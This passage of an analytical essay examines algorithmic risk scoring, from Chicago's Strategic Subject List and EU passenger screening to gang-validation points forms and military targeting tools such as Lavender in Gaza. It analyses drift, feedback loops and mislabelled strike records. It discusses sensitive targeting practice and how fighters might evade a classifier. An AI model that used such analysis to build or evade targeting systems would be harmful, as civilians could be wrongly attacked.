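Joh (2015) reviewed the work of Ferguson and Rich in *What Big Data Means for the Fourth Amendment* and wrote that programs alerting police to suspicious individuals were not yet part of ordinary policing, though both men expected them soon. By then, Chicago's police had been using a list of high-risk people for two years, though officially it was not a list of suspects.

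### The first Chicago list

The Chicago Police Department introduced its Strategic Subject List in 2013, using a model built by researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, evaluated the first version. The model estimated who was likely to become a homicide victim. It had only two inputs, both drawn from arrests in the previous five years. The first was the number of homicide victims who had been arrested with the subject. The second was the number of homicide victims who had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with the subject.

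Police headquarters reviewed the results and put 426 people on the list. Each district commander was to receive the names of the 20 highest-scoring people in the district and of anyone whose estimated risk was at least 500 times that of the general public. Headquarters called them "persons of interest" and let the commanders decide what to do about them. In 10 of the 22 districts, commanders told officers to make contact with people on the list if they noticed them, especially if those people were acting suspiciously. In seven districts, commanders sent officers to find people on the list at home or elsewhere, and in the other five they mixed the two approaches.

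The department would not assign people to the list at random, which would have been the cleanest test. But some people with high scores were not on it, partly because headquarters had discretion and partly because each district had its own quota. Saunders and colleagues used them for comparison. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave the most weight to those who resembled the people on the list in age, arrests, scores and other traits. After weighting, the comparison group had an effective size of about 273 people. They followed both groups for a year.

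The researchers found no evidence that the list reduced violence. Homicides in the city had started to fall before the list was introduced and fell no faster afterwards, and the people on it were no less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed. Three of the 426 people on the list were among the 405 homicide victims citywide that year. Their homicide rate was 233 times that of an average resident, but more than 99 per cent of them were not killed.

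People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting, the only significant difference in gun violence between the two groups. This result rests on very few cases, nine people on the list and five in the matched group. People on the list also had more contact with the police, but that did not account for the arrests. Police officials offered another explanation, that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting.

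Saunders and colleagues found this explanation more plausible than the idea that the list had provoked shootings, though they could not rule that out. They had dates for only five of the nine shootings, and four of those five happened after the list came out. If the police explanation is right, the department used a model for finding likely murder victims, unchanged, to find suspects. The model's inputs came from arrest records, and the police already knew the people it picked out, so this second use must have seemed natural to a detective with an unsolved shooting.

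### What drove the later scores

By its fifth version, the model predicted whether someone would be a "party to violence", meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting, and produced a single score for both. The city's description of the dataset, *Strategic Subject List*, gives a scale from 0 to 500 and eight attributes, which exclude race and sex: age at the latest arrest, the number of times the person had been shot or assaulted, arrests for violence, drugs and weapons, gang affiliation, and the trend in recent criminal activity.

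The city released 398,684 scores without names after the Chicago Sun-Times fought for the data. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017) found that age accounted for about 89 per cent of the variation in scores. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) estimated that each additional decade of age lowered the score by about 40 points, and noted that nobody over 30 scored 480 or more. Being shot or assaulted raised the score much more than a weapons arrest did, and gang affiliation made almost no difference.

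These are sensible predictors of who will be involved in a shooting but very poor grounds for suspecting someone of a crime. A court would not accept that a man is nineteen and was shot last year as a reason to search him. But a model that predicts victims and offenders together gives those two facts more weight than a record of carrying illegal guns.

Both analyses were attempts to reconstruct a secret formula, and they missed part of it. South Side Weekly described a Black teenager with the maximum score of 500 who had four drug arrests and had recently been beaten up, but had never been shot or arrested for violence or a gun crime. About 240 other people had similar profiles but not the same score. According to View From the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook*, which summarised the investigation, the scores differed because a second step adjusted them for a person's associates,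 including the records of people arrested with him. The city's list of attributes did not mention this step, so a teenager who wanted to challenge his score would not have known that other people's records had raised it.

The police department compared the list to a credit score. Its spokesman, Anthony Guglielmi, called it "simply a tool that calculates risk" and said people came to the department's attention only if they scored 250 or above. Posadas counted 287,404 people with scores over 250, or 72 per cent of everyone in the data. Chicago magazine reported that 56 per cent of the city's Black men aged 20 to 29 had a score of some kind.

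The highest scores did predict violence. More than a third of the people with a score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016, according to The New York Times, although the released scores may have been slightly inflated for people who had been shot that year. However, violence was less concentrated than the police had suggested. The superintendent, Eddie Johnson, had said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of it, but the 1,400 people with the highest scores accounted for less than 20 per cent of the city's gun violence.

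These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a high score helps a detective. If a fifth of the city's shooters are among the top 1,400, the average person in that group has a one-in-7,000 chance of being the shooter in any particular case. That is nearly 500 times the chance for the average resident outside the group, so the list is informative. But a detective who knows only that a man is on the list has almost no reason to think he committed a particular shooting.

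### What the inspector found

The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it. Two months later, the Chicago Office of Inspector General published its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), which examined the last two versions of the model. The inspector wrote that everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, whether or not the arrest was for violence. Posadas had counted more than 130,000 people in the public data without any arrest, and nobody has publicly reconciled the two accounts. A gunshot victim whom police had never arrested had no score, because the department had no identification number for him.

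Some official uses of the score were benign. It could lead to a "custom notification", a visit in which officers warned someone of his risk and offered social services. But a police order allowed harsher charges if officers arrested him again after such a visit. The score was also one of ten possible criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution for repeat offenders. From March 2015, officers referred to scores in arrest reports. Prosecutors and the county sheriff could also see the scores.

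Many of the people who used the scores did not know what they meant. A district commander estimated that 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were. The department's data identified 16.3 per cent as confirmed gang members. The officers had come to see the list as a list of gangsters, a category that neither the law nor the model had defined. Better training might have corrected this, but the only training material for commanders dated from the third version of the model and described inputs that the fifth version no longer used.

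The inspector also objected that the model counted an arrest as evidence that the person had committed the crime, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges or a jury had acquitted him. A man could therefore have a higher score, and face harsher charges later, because of an offence no court had found him guilty of. The department had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and neither it nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five. The police were already using the fifth version when RAND published its report on the first.

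No court appears to have ruled on whether a Chicago score could justify a stop. Officers had little need to rely on one, since they can approach and talk to anyone without reasonable suspicion, as long as the person is free to leave. Police can therefore give someone a great deal of attention because of his score without ever citing it as the legal reason for a stop.

### Air passengers in the European Union

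Border agencies have more freedom than city police. *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms* examines predictive software at the US border, where the Fourth Amendment gives travellers weaker protection. But in the European Union, a court has set fairly detailed rules for how automated screening must relate to suspicion.

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their booking records to a national office called a passenger information unit. The records include itineraries and contact, payment and baggage details. The unit automatically compares them with databases of wanted people and objects, and may also check them against "pre-determined criteria". Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the European Commission as explaining that such criteria draw on past investigations and intelligence to find passengers who fit "certain abstract profiles". The criteria are meant to identify criminals and terrorists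 whom the authorities do not yet know, and armies run classifiers over whole populations for the same reason.

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the system. In case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Citing a Commission working document, the judges noted that when staff individually reviewed the people flagged by automated processing in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six were incorrect matches. Precision was therefore at most 17 per cent. This figure combines database matches with matches to criteria, so it does not show how well the profiles worked by themselves. It probably also overstates the share of flagged people who were criminals, because a match confirmed on review only gives the police a reason to investigate further.

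The Court found that the system could still be useful despite so many errors, since it had already helped to identify some dangerous passengers. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human review. The unit may pass a match on to the police only if that review has found something capable of raising a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. The police may not base a decision that significantly affects a passenger on automated processing alone.

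The Court also required the criteria to target people who might reasonably be suspected of offences that the directive covers, and barred criteria that disadvantage people, even indirectly, because of race, religion, political opinion or other protected traits. The criteria may refer to specific features of people's behaviour when preparing for and taking a flight, if experience suggests a link to these crimes, and they must take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. A learned score could in theory account for exonerating circumstances through negative weights, but only if they appear in its data.

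The directive requires criteria to be set in advance, so the Court held that it rules out machine-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". The Court added that such systems might be too opaque for anyone to understand why they had flagged a passenger. Reviewers could then not properly check the match, and the passenger might be unable to challenge it in court.

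Read literally, this bar covers only systems that keep changing by themselves, so a unit could still use a model that it trained once, had people approve and then left fixed. A broader reading would cover that model too, because a model with a million fixed weights can be just as opaque as one that changes every night. The broader reading fits the Court's reasons better.

### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

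Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as behaviour, movements or reliability. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

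The article makes an exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". A detective who has a witness and a number plate may therefore use software to help analyse the evidence against the car's owner. The Act's preamble adds that the ban does not cover tools that do not profile individuals, such as those that use known smuggling routes to predict where customs officers will find drugs. The Act as a whole does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as an army's targeting software.

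The exception comes close to the distinction in *Terry*, since it requires facts about a crime before the software is used. A score that made the driver a suspect because of his age, address and friends would not meet the exception. A list like Chicago's is harder to classify. Chicago's list predicted victims as well as offenders, whereas the ban concerns only the risk of committing an offence. It also used arrest records, and a police force might argue that an arrest is a verifiable fact linked to crime. But the exception requires facts about the particular activity in which the person may be involved, and a drug arrest in 2014 has no direct link to a shooting in 2016.

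Much will depend on the word "solely". A force may claim that the ban no longer applies because the developer added one input that is not profiling, or because an officer looks briefly at each score. The second argument is weaker, because "solely" refers to what the risk assessment is based on, and an officer's brief look adds no facts to it.

### Points for gang membership

An agency can replace a legal test with proxies without using machine learning. In March 2025 the Trump administration invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. A Department of Justice memo defined an "alien enemy" as a person who was at least fourteen, a citizen of Venezuela, neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and a member of the gang "as determined by reference to" a form called the Alien Enemy Validation Guide.

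Officers can usually check the first three conditions from documents. For the fourth, they add up points. The scoring guide became public when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed it in a lawsuit against the deportations (Romero and Garcia, *Documents appear to show how Trump admin identifies Venezuelan gang members*, ABC News, 2025). It lists 20 observations, each worth between two and ten points, in categories that include court outcomes, criminal conduct and symbolism (NPR report on Aspen Public Radio, 2025). People with eight points or more are "validated as members" (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Proclamation 10903*, 2025). According to Latin Times, those with six or seven "may be validated".

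Like the logistic regression that scored the driver, the form adds up weights and compares the sum with a threshold, but officials chose its numbers. A tattoo "denoting membership/loyalty" to the gang is worth four points, TEGNA reported, half of the eight an officer needs. Some of the other observations, such as a conviction for a crime that advanced the gang's aims, are real evidence of membership. But the total does not show whether a man reached eight points through a conviction or through his appearance and acquaintances.

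The ACLU disputed the proxies themselves. Law & Crime reports that the ACLU's motion cited experts on the gang who said Tren de Aragua has never used tattoos or hand signs to show membership. If they are right, the tattoo item adds points for something that has no connection with the gang, and a model trained on reliable examples of members might have given it a weight close to zero. But a hand-made form is easier to challenge than such a model, because anyone who reads it can see that a tattoo adds four points.

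The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, defended the process, saying that the Department of Homeland Security used "a litany of criteria" to make sure that people qualified as foreign terrorists and for deportation. The guide also allows some human judgment. According to the Miami Herald, officers must consult a supervisor and the agency's lawyers before some decisions, and they can use ordinary immigration law for someone they decide not to validate. But the memo ties the definition of an enemy to the form, so a supervisor who follows it will ask how many points the man has, although the proclamation requires deciding whether he belongs to the gang. In April 2025 the Supreme Court held that people facing removal under the Act must receive notice and a chance to challenge their removal in court, where a judge can ask directly whether they belong to the gang.

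Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also uses software that combines records from many sources. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on ELITE, a tool made by the data company Palantir, relying on internal ICE material, procurement records and an officer's sworn testimony. ELITE puts possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each of them and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Its data include addresses from the federal health department. The officer, who testified in an Oregon case, compared ELITE to an ordinary map application and described using it to find areas where many targets might live.

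This score is narrower than Chicago's because it estimates only where someone lives, while the legal grounds for arresting him come from other records. The difficulty arises when officers arrive. Suppose the tool estimates with 90 per cent confidence that a man with a deportation order lives in a building with 40 adults. That may be a good reason to look for him there, but officers learn nothing specific from it about the neighbour who walks out first.

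## How do the category and the population change after deployment?

A classifier can go out of date because training sets its weights on records from one period and the agency then applies them to people in a later one. Researchers call changes between the two periods drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) sorts these changes using probability notation. Here x stands for a person's recorded features, and y is 1 if the person is a fighter and 0 if not.

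The distribution of profiles, P(x), changes when the agency scores different people. Suppose the armed group captures a port and the agency starts scoring the fishermen there, who leave at night and have no phone signal for days. A given profile may still mean what it did before, but the training file contained few profiles like theirs, so the model has to extrapolate.

P(y), the base rate, changes when people join or leave the armed group. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* cites American intelligence estimates suggesting that Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war. The base rate can also fall. In the invented territory of a million adults, 3 per cent are fighters. If half of them go home for good after a ceasefire, the precision of the classifier that flags 80 per cent of fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else drops from 71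 per cent to 55 per cent, although the classifier itself has not changed.

P(y | x), the chance that a person with features x is a fighter, falls when the base rate of fighters falls. It can also change when people's habits change. For example, if the phone company stops selling contracts and everyone has to buy prepaid cards, owning one no longer distinguishes fighters from anyone else.

The agency can also change its working definition of y, and this is the only one of the four changes that alters what "militant" means. Suppose the agency orders its analysts to count civil defence workers as militants. The workers keep their jobs, phones and habits, so every record stays the same, but the "correct" label for 1,000 people switches from 0 to 1. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) describes the same effect in stored transactions, whose correct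 label can change when someone revises a business or compliance rule.

Changing one clause of a definition can change how a model labels a text. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026), three language models labelled texts about political violence under different definitions. All three counted one text as an assassination under the Global Terrorism Database's definition, but not under a definition that required the target to have died. The models also made mistakes in applying the definitions. Every text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one, yet the models rejected between 4.5 and 9.6 per cent of such texts under the looser one.

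The broader definition of a "Hamas operative" that the officer B. described in the use of Lavender changed the category, while the lower threshold did not. The law of targeting stayed the same throughout.

### When everyone changes phones

Before a war, 40 per cent of the territory's fighters and 2 per cent of its civilians change phones within three months. During the war, people lose phones, break them and lend them to relatives, and 60 per cent of each group change phones within three months. Fighters remain 3 per cent of the population.

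| | Before the war | During the war |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters who change phones | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Civilians who change phones | 19,400 | 582,000 |
| Total | 31,400 | 600,000 |
| Chance that someone who changes phones is a fighter | 38% | 3% |

A new phone is no longer evidence that its owner is a fighter, because the owner is now just as likely to be one as any adult in the territory. A logistic regression trained on this one feature before the war would give it a weight of about 3.5, while training on accurate wartime data would give it a weight of zero. A deployed model keeps its prewar weight until someone retrains it.

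If the agency flags everyone who changes phones, its list grows from 31,400 people to 600,000. The number of fighters on the list also rises, from 12,000 to 18,000, so an agency that counted only the fighters it caught would conclude that the tool had improved.

Something similar may have happened in Gaza. Sariel's book treats changing phones as suspicious, but one of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said this was routine in wartime. Changes of address, another of Sariel's examples, also became ordinary. Human Rights Watch reports that on 13 October 2023 the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. A family that followed the army's instructions and had to move again would have fit Sariel's description of a suspect more closely. This matters only if Lavender used these traits and its developers kept their peacetime weights after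 the war began.

### How armies record the people they kill

An agency needs new labels to keep a model current, and the people it has already attacked or arrested are a convenient source. If it records them as confirmed cases, the model's old scores help determine its new labels. There is no public evidence that any army has trained a classifier on its strike records. But journalists and officials have described how armies count the dead, and their accounts show what kind of labels those records would supply.

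The best-known example is the Obama administration's reported practice of counting military-age men killed in strike zones as combatants. The 2012 New York Times report quoted by CFR mentions one exception, for men whom explicit intelligence proved innocent after their deaths. Under such a rule, a man nobody knows anything about is recorded as a combatant, although the law presumes that he is a civilian.

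One commenter on Heller's Opinio Juris post about this warned that the account came from unnamed officials, who might have misunderstood or simplified the rule. Another pointed out that assessing a strike afterwards is different from deciding beforehand whether it is legal. The second point is a good defence of the strikes, or at least a reason not to judge them by the count. But it does not help a developer who takes labels from the records, because the records contain the later assessment.

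The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) later gave the government's own account. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) states that men of military age may be non-combatants and that analysts do not deem all such men near a target to be combatants. It counts 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, with 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths and 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths. The non-combatant range includes people for whom there was too little evidence of combatant status, the reverse of the rule reported in 2012. Both accounts could be true, since ODNI also writes that the review process had "evolved over time".

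Non-governmental organisations estimated between 200 and slightly more than 900 non-combatant deaths for the same period. ODNI attributes the gap partly to intelligence that these organisations lack and partly to misinformation spread by armed groups. In *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the journalist Charlie Savage found the low official figure of 64 puzzling because two strikes seemed to account for all of those deaths. A 2009 strike in Yemen is believed to have killed 41 Bedouins who were camping beside an al-Qaeda camp and selling it food, and a 2011 strike in Pakistan killed between 26 and 48 people, most of them apparently villagers at a meeting about a mining dispute.

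Savage suspected that the military had counted the Bedouins as something like enemy contractors. The Pentagon replied that people who only provide support services to an armed group are non-combatants, even if they are inside the target and know it may be attacked. This rule closely matches the ICRC's tests, and Savage accepted that his theory appeared to be wrong. But the reply does not explain the low figure, and the Pentagon was not speaking for the CIA, which carried out the strike in Pakistan.

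Leaked military documents suggest that units in the field used a looser rule. According to The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary*, American forces killed 155 people in north-eastern Afghanistan over five months, 19 of them intended targets. They classified at least 136 others as "enemy killed in action", the term they used when they missed their target and killed someone else. Some of the 136 may well have been fighters. But if a developer had used this list as a file of militants, about 88 per cent of the people on it would have been labelled militants because they were near someone else.

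More recent American strikes on boats, which the United States says are meant to curtail drug smuggling, raise the same problem. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) counts 81 destroyed vessels. A CNN report republished by Egypt Independent describes briefings in which military officials spoke of "enemy combatants" but acknowledged that they did not know the names of the people killed. The officials said that the targets' actions matched intelligence about what they called terrorist activity. So the pattern that led the military to attack these people was also its reason for calling them combatants afterwards.

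An Israeli intelligence source who had accompanied troops in Gaza told +972 Magazine that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". The magazine had earlier reported that a battalion in Rafah killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded all of them as terrorists, although an officer there testified that all but two were unarmed. Haaretz found that of 200 "terrorists" the army said one division had killed, only 10 could be verified as Hamas operatives. The army's Southern Command probably relied on such reports when it estimated, without a list of names, that 17,000 militants had been killed.

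Military intelligence kept a separate database of 47,653 people whom it considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as certainly or probably dead. A source familiar with the database said that each death listed as certain was linked to a specific piece of intelligence. The army did not dispute these figures at first, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why. If the sources are right, a developer's choice of record matters a great deal. The named database still depends on how the army decided who belonged in it, but a person does not enter it merely because a soldier has killed him.

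### Patrols and the crimes they find

Police produce a similar loop through patrols and arrests. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied it using drug crime in Oakland, California, because health surveys give an estimate of drug use that does not depend on the police. They built a synthetic population matching the city's demographics and used a 2011 national survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely poor, non-white areas as elsewhere.

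Lum and Isaac then gave the police data to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts. The algorithm assumes that a crime makes others nearby more likely, somewhat as an earthquake does with aftershocks, and picks places for police to patrol the next day. It mostly chose places where police had already recorded many drug crimes. It would have sent targeted patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

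To include feedback, they assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. She also argued that the feedback result does not depend on the survey estimates, because even data that were representative at the start would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts. She is right, although the 20 per cent increase in recorded crime was an assumption, and the size of the effect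 in a real city depends on how much more crime officers find when they look harder.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the area of that colour. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Let p be A's share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is then

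pλ_A / (pλ_A + (1 − p)λ_B)

Suppose police have a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime when they visit area A and an 11 per cent chance in area B, and the urn starts with equal numbers of both colours. A receives 47.6 per cent of the new balls, which matches its true share of the crime. But those balls gradually lower A's share of the urn, so police visit A less often. When that share reaches 47.6 per cent, A receives only 45.2 per cent of the new balls. A's share keeps falling, and Ensign and colleagues proved that the police eventually go only to B. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the split settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the police never learn that the areas are alike.

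They also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's figures for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Given the estimated rates of drug use, the area with more recorded incidents should have received 56.7 per cent of the police, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the effect, since residents can report crimes whether or not police are present. When these reports had the same weight as the crimes police discovered, the split was closer to the correct one but still wrong.

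Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding incidents that police discover in each area in proportion to the time they spend there. If police spend 90 per cent of their time in A and the rest in B, they should discard 90 per cent of the incidents they discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. If p is the share of time spent in A and λ is each area's crime rate, the chance of recording a crime becomes p × λ_A × (1 − p) in A and (1 − p) × λ_B × p in B. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so recorded crimes are proportional to the true crime rates. Filtering PredPol's input in this way also made its forecasts fluctuate around the correct split, although they remained noisy. The correction assumes that police find crime at its true rate when they visit, and that residents report it at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting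 varies with the area and the type of crime.

These models forecast places, but the same arithmetic applies to people if police search those with high scores and find drugs only on the people they search. The urn model produces runaway feedback even though its police never record a crime that did not happen. Strike records can have a further problem, because an army that records everyone it kills as a militant adds false labels to an unrepresentative sample. Discarding some of those records would leave the rest just as unreliable.

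### People respond to being scored

People may also change their behaviour because of a model. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalised the theory of performative prediction, which concerns predictions that change what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an application that recommends the fastest road, which then fills with drivers who follow the recommendation. Loan applicants may rearrange their finances to raise their credit scores until the scores no longer predict who will repay.

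After deployment, P(x, y) becomes P_θ(x, y) because the data now depend on θ, the weights of the model in use. The model is performatively stable if, after an agency deploys it and people respond, retraining on the new data gives θ again. A stable model can still be inaccurate. In the urn example, once police go only to B, all new records come from B, so retraining sends the police back to B even though the model's estimate of A's crime rate is wrong.

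Fighters have a strong reason to change their behavior in response to a targeting model. Sariel published his examples of suspicious traits in an English-language book two years before the war, so a Hamas member who read it could have learned to keep the same phone and leave his chat groups, though no one has shown that any did. Civilians may also change their habits if they know which ones are dangerous and are able to avoid them, but a relief worker can hardly stop visiting the districts where the fighting is.

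*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model can generalise when its predictions affect the people in its data, the wider population or both. In the worst case, the population defies the predictions while the sample appears to fulfil them. This could happen in targeting if fighters at large gave up the habits that the model looks for while the army recorded everyone it killed for those habits as a militant. The model would then appear almost always right in the data, even as it stopped finding fighters.

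Rodemann and colleagues also found that retraining on samples distorted by earlier predictions can improve the guarantees on a model's performance. They illustrated this with data on job training, where a prediction can affect what happens to someone. Labelling a dead man a militant does not change whether he was one, so a developer could not count on the same benefit from strike records.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that all applied machine learning changes what it predicts, so institutions have to keep supervising it rather than search for a stable model. This is reasonable advice for targeting, but supervisors would need a way to notice the change.

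### Changes that leave no trace in the records

An army seldom learns for certain whether a person it flagged was a fighter, and it learns even less about people it never flagged. It can therefore rarely compare its predictions with what happened, as a bank can once it learns whether a borrower repaid a loan. The army can still monitor the features. If the share of people changing phones rose from 3 per cent to 60 per cent, monitoring would detect the rise but would not show whether fighters, civilians or both had changed their habits.

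The totals can also stay the same, which is worse. Suppose the fighters in the invented territory learn that changing phones is dangerous, and only 600 of the 30,000 still do it. In the same months a popular handset turns out to be faulty, and the number of civilians who change phones rises from 19,400 to 30,800. The total is still 31,400, as it was before the war, but the chance that one of these people is a fighter has dropped from 38 per cent to 1.9 per cent, and changing phones is now slight evidence that someone is a civilian.

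A monitor that uses only phone changes cannot detect a change in fighters' behavior that leaves the overall distribution of phone changes the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic such a monitor calculates depends only on its input data, so if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, the distribution of the statistic does too. In simulations of this kind of change on two datasets, all of the paper's measures stayed at exactly zero. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes the same limit. Adding features may help, because the fighters' new caution could show up elsewhere in their records, but an agency cannot know in advance that it will.

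*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that monitors that do use labels to track accuracy or precision can raise an alarm when only the base rate has changed, because both measures depend on it. In the earlier ceasefire example, precision dropped by 16 points although fighters and civilians behaved as before. The paper proposes tracking measures that do not depend on the base rate, such as the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and working out how much of any change in precision comes from them and how much from the base rate. This requires a reliable supply of labels, even if they arrive late.

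Monitoring a model's input features and errors can fail to reveal a change of definition. If an agency decides to count civil defence workers as militants, the features do not change, so a monitor that tracks them detects nothing. If analysts begin to label people under the new definition, a monitor that tracks errors may record an increase, but a change in people's behaviour could produce the same result. Once developers retrain the model on the new labels, these errors disappear and measured accuracy may be as high as before, although the model now flags different people. Someone would have to consult the order that changed the definition to find out what happened.

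### Retraining on the wrong labels

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift. The EU's top court barred passenger-screening systems that change their own criteria without human review, but people can still retrain a model and approve the result. With accurate labels, retraining would correct the error in the phone example by reducing the weight of a phone change to zero.

Suppose instead that the agency takes its labels from strikes. It has a file of 1,000 known fighters, and during the war 600 of them change phones, the same proportion as in the rest of the population. The army, still using the pre-war model, attacks 1,000 people outside the file because they changed phones. About 30 of them are fighters, but the army records all 1,000 as militants and adds them to the file. It then retrains the model and repeats the process.

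| Labels in the file | Changed phones | Did not change phones | How many times as common the label is among people who changed phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 1.0 |
| After 1,000 people killed | 1,600 | 400 | 2.7 |
| After 2,000 people killed | 2,600 | 400 | 4.3 |
| After 3,000 people killed | 3,600 | 400 | 6.0 |

From the original labels, the model would have learned that a phone change doesn't help identify fighters. Each round of strikes makes the model treat phone changes as more suspicious, although only about 90 of the 3,000 people killed were fighters. The army's records would list all 3,000 as correct identifications. A rule that cleared some of the dead afterwards would slow this down, but only to the extent that someone investigated them.

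Changes of definition also accumulate in a training file. If half of its labels were assigned when "militant" meant a member of the fighting wing and half when it also included civil defence, the model learns a mixture of the two definitions that no one chose. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning* starts from the revised rule instead of waiting for a statistical signal, and traces which parts of the learned category the revision affects. An agency could do this if it had recorded what each person did, because it could then apply the new rule to the old facts. If it had kept only the 1-or-0 labels, analysts would have to go back to the evidence for every person in the file, including those who have died.

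## Can a human or a language model restore the legal definition on review?

Armies answer most of these problems by saying that the software only nominates people and a human analyst then decides whether each one is a lawful target. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF states that its tools "cannot constitute the sole basis for identifying a target", in line with its earlier statement that an analyst must verify each target independently.

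### Twenty seconds per target

The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described a much less thorough check on alleged junior militants in the first weeks of the Gaza war. They said that once the army had approved Lavender's lists, they only had to verify that a flagged person was male. The army assumed that a flagged woman was a mistake, because the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. B., the senior officer, said he spent 20 seconds on each target, often just long enough to hear a voice, and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Permission to bomb still depended on a separate estimate of the harm to other people.

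This check could not catch what B. considered Lavender's most common error. A militant would give his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. The new owner would pass the check because he was male, and the army would bomb him at home with his family.

Another officer defended the practice by saying that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". The army uses "incriminate" to mean assembling the evidence against someone. The workload explains his view. Checking 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, which is still a short time to work out a stranger's role in an armed group, it would take 100 analysts 37 days of ten-hour shifts.

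Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that an army which deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. The ICRC accepts that urgency can affect how certain an attacker must be. But the officers said the army preferred to bomb these men in their homes, usually at night. The law allows an army to attack a fighter while he sleeps, but the army rarely has to decide within 20 seconds whether a sleeping man is a fighter.

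Some researchers doubt the officers' account. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", but the footnote does not say how long officers took. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Their explanation overlaps with B.'s, since he described the short check as the army's protocol, not his own carelessness. Sylvia (2025) concludes from the available information that the army used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. If that is right, the number of cases grew faster than the time available to review them.

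### What a reviewer would have to find out

Suppose an analyst receives the file of the ministry driver, with his score of 0.82. She first has to confirm that the phone records are his. Then she needs evidence that he has a lasting fighting role, such as orders he has given or attacks he has joined, or that he is taking part in a particular hostile act. To establish the latter, she would have to know what is in his truck, who is waiting for it and what they will do with it. She should also look for innocent explanations, such as a ministry work schedule that accounts for his trips, and treat him as a civilian if she still has doubts.

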